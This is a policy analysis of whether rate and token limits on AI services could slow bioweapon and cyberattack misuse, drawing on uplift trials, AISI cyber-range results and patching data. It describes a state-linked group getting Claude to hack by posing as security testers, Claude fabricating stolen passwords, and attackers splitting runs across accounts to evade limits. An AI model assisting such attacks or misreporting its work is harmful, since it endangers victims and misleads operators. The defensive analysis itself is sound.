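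Hong and colleagues ran a trial with tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. They recorded when each person succeeded at each task, so their results give rough empirical versions of *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) and *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*).

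The clearest difference was in cell culture, which required participants to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh dishes. The median time to success was 31 days with AI and 45 without, so the AI group was about 1.45 times as fast. Under the rate-limit extension, a stretch of the same factor would cancel the gain. For someone who wants 23 prompts a day, that stretch corresponds to a cap of about 16 prompts a day.

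This cap is much looser than the two a day in the invented example because the speed-up is much smaller. It is also very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the median is 21 to 42 days with AI, while the interval without AI starts at 35 days and has no upper limit within the trial. The calculation also assumes that a shortage of prompts slows down the whole task, which can't be right, since cells divide at the same rate however many prompts are allowed.

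People who used the AI more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, so a cap on use might have made little difference to the heavy users' results. But people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

The trial found no uplift for a delay to remove on the three core tasks together. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. These are too few successes to estimate a curve. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More capable models released since the trial may also provide more uplift.

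Zhang and colleagues tracked progress over hours instead of weeks. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and gave their best answer so far at regular intervals. On most of the tests, scores rose over time with AI but stayed largely flat without it. Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

A flat curve does not fit well with the uplift model, which assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. If people without AI make no progress, no number of extra days would bring them level with people who have it, so no slowdown would exactly cancel the AI's advantage. A rate limit would still hold back someone with only 13 hours, but someone with a month could wait for the answers and keep nearly all the benefit.

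Neither trial varied how quickly the AI answered. Zhang and colleagues limited one tool, Google's Deep Research, to one request an hour, but participants could use other models in the meantime, and the trial had no comparison group without the limit. A direct test would give some participants 20 queries a day and others four, and let both groups continue until they succeeded or gave up.

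## Harms that need a large volume of model output

The attackers in the calculations so far wanted at most a few dozen queries a day, so only a very strict limit would slow them. Some harms require far more model output, and a limit that someone asking for advice would hardly notice might prevent those harms.

### Advice and labour

Ryan Greenblatt contrasted biological weapons with cybercrime in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. He imagined a small team of people who are not top experts getting stuck while trying to build a biological weapon, then getting the equivalent of many hours of expert advice from a model. He assumed this would take at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands.

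Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. Unless a model is far better at hacking than they are, it adds to the damage from cybercrime mainly by making their labour cheaper, which takes many queries. Greenblatt suggested that limiting cybercrime queries to 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million.

Both figures are rough assumptions. Greenblatt says he is not a biosecurity expert, and he considers in a footnote whether 1 to 30 very good answers might be dangerous. He doubts that such answers would help much, but accepts that people might disagree. The delay a rate limit causes depends heavily on how many answers are needed. At four queries a day, 30 answers take about a week, 300 take two and a half months, and 3,000 take about two years.

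A newer laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides a little evidence on Greenblatt's biological figure. The novices in the trial sent 23 prompts a day, or about 900 each if they came in five days a week for eight weeks. That total is within Greenblatt's range, but the AI gave them no clear benefit on the core tasks.

The cybercrime figure implies about $1,000 of damage per query. Greenblatt may have been thinking of shorter exchanges than those of today's AI agents, which send a new query for every action. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, let models take 1,000 turns per attempt. At that length, 100,000 queries would cover only 100 attempts, which would have to do an average of $1 million of damage each, counting failures, to reach $100 million. Nobody seems to have published a newer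 estimate of the damage per query, but researchers have since measured how much text a model processes in a whole attack.

A rate limit on each user does not limit the total number of queries from all users. At 20 queries a day, one user would need almost 14 years to send 100,000 queries, but 5,000 users could send that many in one day. Greenblatt proposes instead that the provider estimate the total number of cybercrime queries and consider requiring identity checks if the likely damage passes a threshold.

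### Why some abilities take many tokens

Running a trained model is called inference, and inference scaling means using more computation at that stage to get better results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways to do this. In serial scaling, the model makes one long attempt, during which it can explore, test ideas and fix mistakes. In parallel scaling, it makes several separate attempts, only one of which needs to succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed.

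Before November 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because many models lost track of the task or could not recover from a failure. AISI and Irregular then found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. At that rate, halving the larger budget would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%, and lowering it to 5% would require cutting the budget by 96%. A rate limit would have this effect only on someone who runs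 out of time before using the full budget.

A model needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimates that, in hacking and software engineering, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

Other subjects benefit much less from larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens improved the average score by only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by about 12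 percentage points.

Low throughput could more plausibly prevent hacking than harms that rely on written advice. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. HealthBench does not test help with weapons, but its results suggest that written advice may improve little after a few thousand words. Even at one token a second, a service would produce 16,000 tokens in under five hours.

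### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures whole attacks on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The Last Ones, the range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

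AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

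AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, the range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. But more tokens do not help indefinitely. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview's progress levelled off before 100 million tokens, after it had completed a high average number of steps. The progress of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, also levelled off, probably because it was not capable enough to get further.

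These networks were easy targets, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, and represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the designers strengthened its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research section.

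Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

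AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so a criminal using the public versions would first have to get past those. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. A real attack might therefore take more tokens. Help from a skilled person might reduce the number, but AISI did not measure this effect.

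### Converting tokens into days

Generating 100 million tokens at one token a second takes about 1,157 days, or a little over three years. The table converts several token budgets the same way. The last row comes from MirrorCode, a test in which a model rebuilds existing software from scratch.

| Task | Tokens | At one token a second | At 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's standard limit for a short hacking task | 2.5 million | 29 days | 7 hours |
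| The Last Ones, smallest budget that any model succeeded with | 30 million | 347 days | 3.5 days |
| Zero Energy, median for GPT-6.2 Astra | 73.1 million | 846 days | 8.5 days |
| The Last Ones, full budget | 100 million | 1,157 days | 12 days |
| Rebuilding a program that would take an engineer weeks | up to 1 billion | up to 32 years | up to 116 days |

If a human expert needs 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a model that takes 347 days is of little use to anyone who can do the work or hire someone who can. In the uplift model, the limit makes their AI-assisted path longer than their path without AI. Someone without access to an expert may still find the model worth waiting for.

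But AISI's budgets include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent typically sends the model its notes and recent history with every query. If the model reads 100,000 tokens of history and writes a 1,000-token reply, the query uses 101,000 tokens of the budget, whereas a provider that limits only output would count 1,000.

The $168 price of the Zero Energy runs gives a rough idea of how many of their 73.1 million tokens were output. If GPT-6.2 Astra's output cost $40 per million tokens, as Claude Fable 5.2's does, $168 would buy at most 4.2 million output tokens, even if input were free. A limit of one token a second would then stretch the attack to 49 days or less if it counted only output, compared with 846 days if it counted input too. So a provider that wanted to slow down long attacks would do much better to count both, though this would also affect people who ask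 questions about long documents.

Providers' current rate limits are far too loose to have this effect. A run that produces 4.2 million output tokens in 15.4 hours averages about 4,500 a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 100,000 a minute, enough for 22 such runs at once.

Spending limits are tighter. OpenAI's lowest monthly usage limit, $500, would cover two median runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, and its highest, $200,000, would cover almost 1,200. The lowest limit would hinder a criminal who wanted to attack a new company every day, but he could easily escape it by buying enough credit to move up a tier.

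### Searching for software flaws

Searching for unknown flaws also takes a lot of output, because most attempts fail. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to figures from Anthropic's report, quoted by johnfn on the forum Hacker News, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found one critical flaw and several dozen others. The run that found the critical flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

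The number of runs an attacker needs depends on what he is looking for. If only one run in a thousand finds the flaw he wants, he should expect to need about a thousand. If any of the 40 findings from a thousand runs will do, he needs about 25 runs, which would cost less than $500. Many of those findings may have been useless for an attack, so the true figure is probably between 25 and a thousand runs.

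If a provider allowed each account one run a day, a search that needs 1,000 runs would take 1,000 days on one account. But the runs are independent, so someone with 100 accounts could finish in ten days.

Better models need fewer attempts. Anthropic also asked its models to write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) for flaws they had already found in the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. At Opus 4.6's success rate, an attacker would need more than 100 attempts for each exploit, and a cap on attempts could delay him for months. The same cap would delay an attacker using Mythos Preview far less.

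OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued this trend. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found several zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Its successful runs also cost substantially less at the same price per token. It still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones.

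OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra wrote exploits for recently disclosed browser flaws more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra also used about a quarter of Sol's output tokens in a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. If a limit on output tokens per day made Sol take a month to finish that test, Astra would finish it in about a week under the same limit.

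The hardest work can still take a lot of computation. Socket also describes a test in which Astra looked for a way to break out of a web browser and run programs on the computer. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work at the same time. It first succeeded after 29 hours, though OpenAI's investigators later found that the browser lacked some of its normal protections. If all 64 copies had worked the whole time, the test would have used 1,856 hours of model time, which would take about 77 days if only one copy could run at once.

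### Would the need for computation make open models safer?

If dangerous abilities require tens of millions of tokens, someone has to pay for those tokens. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considered a future in which training larger models brings little further progress, and new abilities come mostly from more computation each time someone uses a model. He concluded that anyone who stole such a model would still have to pay for that computation. For the same reason, open-weight models would be less useful to the public, but also less dangerous.

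Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its training compute by 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about five. A user who spends 100 times as much on inference gets roughly the performance of a model with 25 times the training compute, but pays the higher price for every task. With the same number of chips, the user can also run only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

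The cost of chips limits how fast someone can generate output with an open-weight model. A criminal who can afford only one chip has to wait longer for the same output than one who can afford a thousand. This limit has an advantage over a provider's because criminals cannot avoid it by opening more accounts.

Ord said his argument depends on where the extra computation goes. He also described how developers could use it during training, by letting a model work on problems for a long time and then training a new model to produce the same answers quickly. The developer does the heavy computation once, and everyone who later uses the new model benefits. If the developer releases that model openly, a criminal gets the ability without paying for most of the computation.

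The price of a given level of model ability has also fallen fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Another estimate put the decline at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

In 2026 figures from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 after four months at about 40% of the cost. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, which may reflect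 differences in profit margins as well as in computation.

Ord's argument holds up better for long attacks, because a low price per token doesn't help if the model gets stuck however many tokens it uses. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only until step 11 of 32, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5.

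How long that will last is uncertain. AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking overall, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that these figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Help Net Security reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027.

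An attacker who faces a three-year wait on a provider's service may therefore finish sooner by waiting for an open-weight model that can do the same job and running it as fast as his hardware allows. If that model arrives seven months later, even the strictest limit delays him by little more than seven months.

Computation still matters as prices fall, because a criminal who wants to attack thousands of networks has to pay for each attack. At $168 each, 1,000 attacks of the Zero Energy kind would cost $168,000. If the price fell 45-fold, they would cost less than $4,000. By Ord's argument, defenders therefore have some time after each new ability appears, especially against people with little money, but not lasting protection.

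### When a throughput limit works

A throughput limit prevents a harm if

required output ÷ permitted rate > time the attacker has.

The total output an attacker needs includes the tokens used in failed attempts. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker would need up to 333 million tokens per success on average. The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, so the attacker would need up to 167 million.

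Someone misusing a model is limited by the combined rate permitted across all the accounts he controls. He can easily divide independent agent runs between accounts. He can also divide a single long run if the agent keeps its history on his own computer, because when one account reaches its limit, the agent can send the history to the model through another.

A misuser's time runs out when he reaches a deadline or loses patience. For this comparison, it also runs out once he could do the job another way, such as by hiring a hacker or using a new open-weight model.

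A daily token limit can block a long automated attack without restricting someone who only wants advice. Suppose a provider allows each account one million tokens a day, counting both input and output. An attack like the median Zero Energy run would take 73 days with one account, which is too long for someone who has to strike within a month but not for someone who has six months. With three accounts, it would take about 24 days. Someone who asked short questions and wanted 300 answers of 2,000 tokens each could get them all on the first day.

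Slowing access this much would also block a lot of honest work. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that typical evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models make changes to real software, allow up to 16 million tokens per task. At one million tokens a day, a programmer who needed that many would wait 16 days for a single change.

When each additional attack or message adds to the damage, as in mass fraud, a limit can reduce the damage without preventing it altogether. At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out about 570 attacks a year like the one on Zero Energy, one after another. A limit of a million tokens a day per account would reduce that to five a year, but a criminal with 100 accounts could still carry out about 500.

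## How delay changes the value of AI help in hacking

Rationing a model's output stops a hacker who cannot get enough of it in time. If he instead gets everything he asks for, but three days or a month late, how much he loses depends on how quickly the output goes out of date. In hacking, that can take anywhere from a few seconds to many years.

### Learning and planning

Before an attack, a hacker has to learn how the relevant software works, choose a victim and find out what the victim's systems look like. A model can help with all of this, and its general explanations barely go out of date, so they are almost as useful after a few days' wait.

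Knowledge of a particular victim goes out of date faster, because companies keep changing their systems. The frequency of software updates gives a rough idea of the pace. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, compared nine kinds of product and found that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. A three-day wait is 15% of the interval for phones and less than 2% for industrial systems. Most updates change only a small part of the software, so the hacker loses less than these percentages suggest.

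### Flaws that nobody else has reported

A zero-day keeps its full value until someone else reports the flaw. If a model finds one for a hacker and the provider delivers the finding three days late, the hacker loses those three days but can still use the flaw unless someone reported it in the meantime.

For a long time that was very unlikely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, also published by RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits gathered by one group of researchers between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter stayed secret for less than about 18 months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. The average is partly an extrapolation, since more than half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended. Some may never expire, because nobody maintains the products they are in any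 more.

Ablon and Bogart also measured what share of the group's secret flaws outsiders found. The median was 5.8% in a year and 0.9% in 90 days. They suggested that the overlap may be small because flaws are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, or because flaws are so hard to find that few people find any. Both could be true.

The table below shows the chance that a finding becomes public while the hacker waits for it, assuming the chance is the same every day. The second row uses the average life of exploits that the group had bought rather than developed. The last two rows use invented figures to show the effect of shorter lives.

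| Average life of a secret flaw | Lost during a three-day wait | Lost during a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 years | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 30 days | 10% | 63% |
| 7 days | 35% | 99% |

Far more defenders have since joined the search, using AI. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have a private mailing list for security flaws. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, wrote in a comment on the news site LWN, *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), that the list had grown from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026, most of them correct. The list also received duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same flaw, and this had never happened before.

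If that means one duplicate a day, between a tenth and a fifth of the reports were duplicates. Tarreau was counting overlap among people who report what they find, while Ablon and Bogart counted overlap between a secret collection and the public record. Even so, the difference between their figures is large, and duplicate finds have led the kernel developers to change their rules. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that these bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

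The same thing has happened to other software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 25 security flaws in January 2026 and 423 in April, according to Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* A search with Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in April. Fixes had already risen to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla's helpers were using an older model.

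Some flaws that AI has found are very old. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026) describes a roughly $10,000 scan of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The scan found a 16-year-old flaw in code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* explains the change as a move from sparse to dense sampling. When searching took a lot of skilled labour, attackers and defenders each covered a small part of the world's software and rarely found the same flaws, which favoured attackers. AI lets defenders search whole programs. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code its users reviewed. If he is right, later models will never find as many old flaws in that code.

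He also expects attackers and defenders who search the same code with the same model to find many of the same flaws. A slow service is therefore worse for hackers, because the flaws they find with a public model are the ones its other customers are most likely to report while the hackers wait. Hackers would do better to search code that defenders have neglected, where a flaw may still last for years. Nobody appears to have repeated RAND's measurement for 2026, so it is hard to say which row of the table best fits a typical flaw.

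### Known flaws and the race to patch

When the software's maker publishes a fix, or patch, the flaw becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still open on every machine without the patch. The patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they then race to write an exploit before their targets update.

Defenders used to have weeks to install a fix before attackers exploited the flaw. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Writing an exploit for a zero-day took a median of 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's data.

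Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several of the company's models 18 recent patches to write exploits from, all for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. It did comparably well on Windows, although Microsoft does not publish the source code. It wrote eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000, and these gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Models that anyone could buy at the time did worse, even with their safeguards off. The best of them, Opus 4.8, wrote two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

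The tests covered only one step of an attack, writing the exploit. The Firefox exploits worked against only one component of the browser, and the Windows exploits required an account on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to require the scarcest skill, and Xiao and colleagues think AI has largely removed that bottleneck.

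The value of a late exploit depends on how fast people install patches. The best evidence concerns flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists because attackers have used them. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data from the security company Qualys on 527 million cases of a listed flaw on a machine in 2025. Organisations had fixed 12% of these before CISA listed the flaw, and 35% were still open 28 days after the listing. CISO Platform, an outlet for security managers, reports from the same analysis that 60–70% were open after seven days, even at well-run organisations.

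The table reads three delays off this curve. The figures for three and 30 days are estimates from the nearest published points.

| When the exploit arrives | Share still open | Number still open |
|---|---|---|
| One hour after the listing | about 88% | about 460 million |
| Three days after | about 77% | about 405 million |
| 30 days after | about 34% | about 180 million |

Suppose a hacker would need 30 days to write the exploit himself. With instant help from a model, he can reach 88% of the machines instead of 34%, a gain of 54 percentage points. A three-day delay cuts that gain by 11 points, or about a fifth. A provider would have to hold the exploit back for the full 30 days to eliminate the gain.

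A criminal who will attack anyone may not care about the machines lost to a delay either, because even after a month he has far more targets than he can handle. Someone who wants to get into one particular company does care, because a delay lowers the chance that the company is still exposed.

CISA lists a flaw only once attackers have used it, so the curve misses the first days after a patch comes out, when nearly every machine is still vulnerable. The curve also describes flaws that organisations had an official reason to fix quickly, and they probably fix others more slowly. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. An organisation that patches in the order of Microsoft's ratings would leave such flaws until last.

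Where patching is fast, a month's delay makes an exploit nearly useless, though a three-day delay may make little difference. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and forces them to restart on day 11. Most of the machines would still be vulnerable to an exploit that arrived on day three, but almost none would be by day 30.

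A given delay helps more when the software maker releases patches faster. Firefox updates itself, but Mozilla's fixes were visible in its public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. A hacker who got his exploit three days after a fix appeared there would typically still have 16 days in which ordinary users couldn't install the fix. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases. If a fix now reaches users within a week, a three-day delay takes away more than 40% of the time the hacker has before they get it.

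In Verizon's annual data breach report, which uses the Qualys data, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The share of listed flaws that organisations had fully patched fell from 38% to 26%. Abbasi does not attribute this to less diligent work. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days while the number of cases grew by 78% in a year.

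Attackers have also started exploiting flaws before patches come out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. This mean can hide a lot of variation, since one flaw that attackers used in secret for months offsets many that they first used a few weeks after the patch. For flaws exploited before their patches came out, only later attackers had to worry about the patch.

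All of this assumes that the provider delivers a finished exploit late. Delaying every answer would slow an attacker much more. If an exploit takes 200 queries in sequence and each answer takes an hour, the hour-long job that Xiao and colleagues measured would last more than eight days. On the CISA curve, roughly 60% of the machines would still be vulnerable by then. A very low limit on throughput would slow the attacker even more. At one token a second, an attempt using the test's full budget of three million tokens would take 35 days.

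Such a limit would also reduce how many flaws a criminal can exploit. Chauvin notes that CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while around 4,000 flaws published that year were rated critical. He thinks most of the gap exists because attackers lacked time to write more exploits. AI could close the gap at a few thousand dollars per exploit, but only for someone who can get enough output from the model.

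### Will flaws expire before anyone can use them?

Jacob Gloudemans argues that hacking may become a poor investment as flaws stay usable for less time. His email *Another possible cyberequilibrium?* (Gloudemans, 2026), which the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog, considers an attacker who has just found a serious zero-day. The attacker will rarely want to use it immediately, because it may work only once or a few times before defenders react. A government, for example, might save it for a war. But if defenders with AI soon find the same flaw, it will probably be fixed before the right moment comes. Gloudemans suggests that, for most systems, looking for flaws may stop being worth the money. Cowen found the idea interesting but would not bet on it.

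A small calculation shows what a slow AI service adds to this. Suppose a secret flaw lasts *L* days on average, a good opportunity to use it comes along every *M* days on average, and the provider delivers the finding *d* days late. If both events are equally likely on any day, the chance that the attacker gets to use the flaw is

*L*/(*L* + *M*) × exp(−*d*/*L*).

An attacker who gets one opportunity a year has an 87% chance of using a flaw before it is fixed if flaws last 6.9 years, with or without a three-day delay. If flaws last 30 days, his chance is 7.6% without the delay and 6.9% with it. Faster bug hunting therefore lowers his chance by about 80 percentage points, and the delay lowers it by less than one more.

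The result is different for a criminal who can make money on any day. With *M* equal to one day and flaws that last 30 days, his chance is 97% with no delay and 88% with a three-day delay. Neither fast patching nor slow delivery gives him much reason to stop. Gloudemans accepts that data theft and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, would continue, but he considers them minor compared with attacks on infrastructure in a conflict.

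thezvi, who discussed the email in his series on Mythos, doubted several of its assumptions. Defenders may not patch well where it counts, and catching an exploit may not protect people against those who already have it. Attackers may also respond by using what they have sooner. As thezvi points out, an intelligence agency can now sit on an exploit for years because it might be very valuable one day. If the agency expects to lose the exploit within weeks, it may decide to use it while it can. Faster patching could then cause some attacks that would otherwise never have happened.

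He also doubted that the supply of flaws is limited. Suppose a hacker finds a new flaw every week and each lasts 30 days on average. The hacker then has about 4.3 usable flaws at any time. A three-day delay reduces that to 3.9, so the short life of each flaw matters little. Halving the number of searches the hacker can run would reduce it to about two. If flaws are plentiful, limiting searches hurts the hacker more than briefly delaying the results.

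The counts so far do not show that the supply of flaws is running out. *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed roughly 972 flaws, a record. Flaws could be practically endless, or Microsoft could be working through a large but finite backlog, as Chauvin's estimate would suggest. Falling counts over the next few years would support Gloudemans.

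Even then, his model would apply only where patches reach the machines. A hacker who finds a flaw in a medical device that never gets updates can wait as long as he likes to use it. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, thinks AI will favour defenders in the long run, and that the flaws Mozilla fixed are gone for good. But he expects a more dangerous period first, because many systems can't be patched or aren't. Chauvin also expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough for this reason.

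### Inside a victim's network

Once a hacker is inside a network, he has to find what he came for before someone notices him and shuts him out. Security firms measure his breakout time, which runs from his first access until he moves on to other machines in the network. Many criminals specialise in getting in and then hand the access over to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that the median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

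A model that takes an hour to answer can't help within 22 seconds, but these criminals save time by preparing earlier. SecurityWeek reported that they install the second group's tools during the original infection, often automatically. A hacker can also prepare with a slow model by having it write his scripts weeks before an attack. The scripts will still run at full speed when he uses them.

A script can't handle every situation, though, because victims' networks differ and an intruder keeps finding things he did not plan for. A model can read what he has found and choose the next step, as one did in the best-documented case of an AI-run intrusion.

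Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

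At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

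Today's rate limits would not have slowed the hackers. Even ten requests a second is 600 a minute, far below the limit on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. The hackers also had more than one account.

A long wait before each answer would have been a serious obstacle. Suppose each of the two jobs needed 200 queries in sequence. At one hour per answer, each job would take more than eight days, and the two together almost 17. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time from a break-in until the victim learns of it, was 14 days in 2025, so a typical intruder who depended on the model would be discovered before finishing both jobs. Claude also fabricated results during the campaign, sometimes reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. With a slow service, the hackers would have had to wait again each time they needed it to retry.

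Spies have more time than that. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated, intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days, and those using one backdoor stayed for nearly 400. Claude kept track of the campaign's work over several days, so the hackers could stop and resume without starting again. A patient group could finish both jobs at an hour per answer and still have months left, so even that delay might not be enough.

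If the model becomes too slow, a state can also have its own staff do the work, which smaller criminals often can't do. Chauvin argues that many households and small firms with weak defences have been safe because skilled intruders had better uses for their time. He fears that cheap AI agents will end this protection and could increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more. Slow answers would preserve some of the protection, because an intruder who gets only one an hour has to do most of the work himself again.

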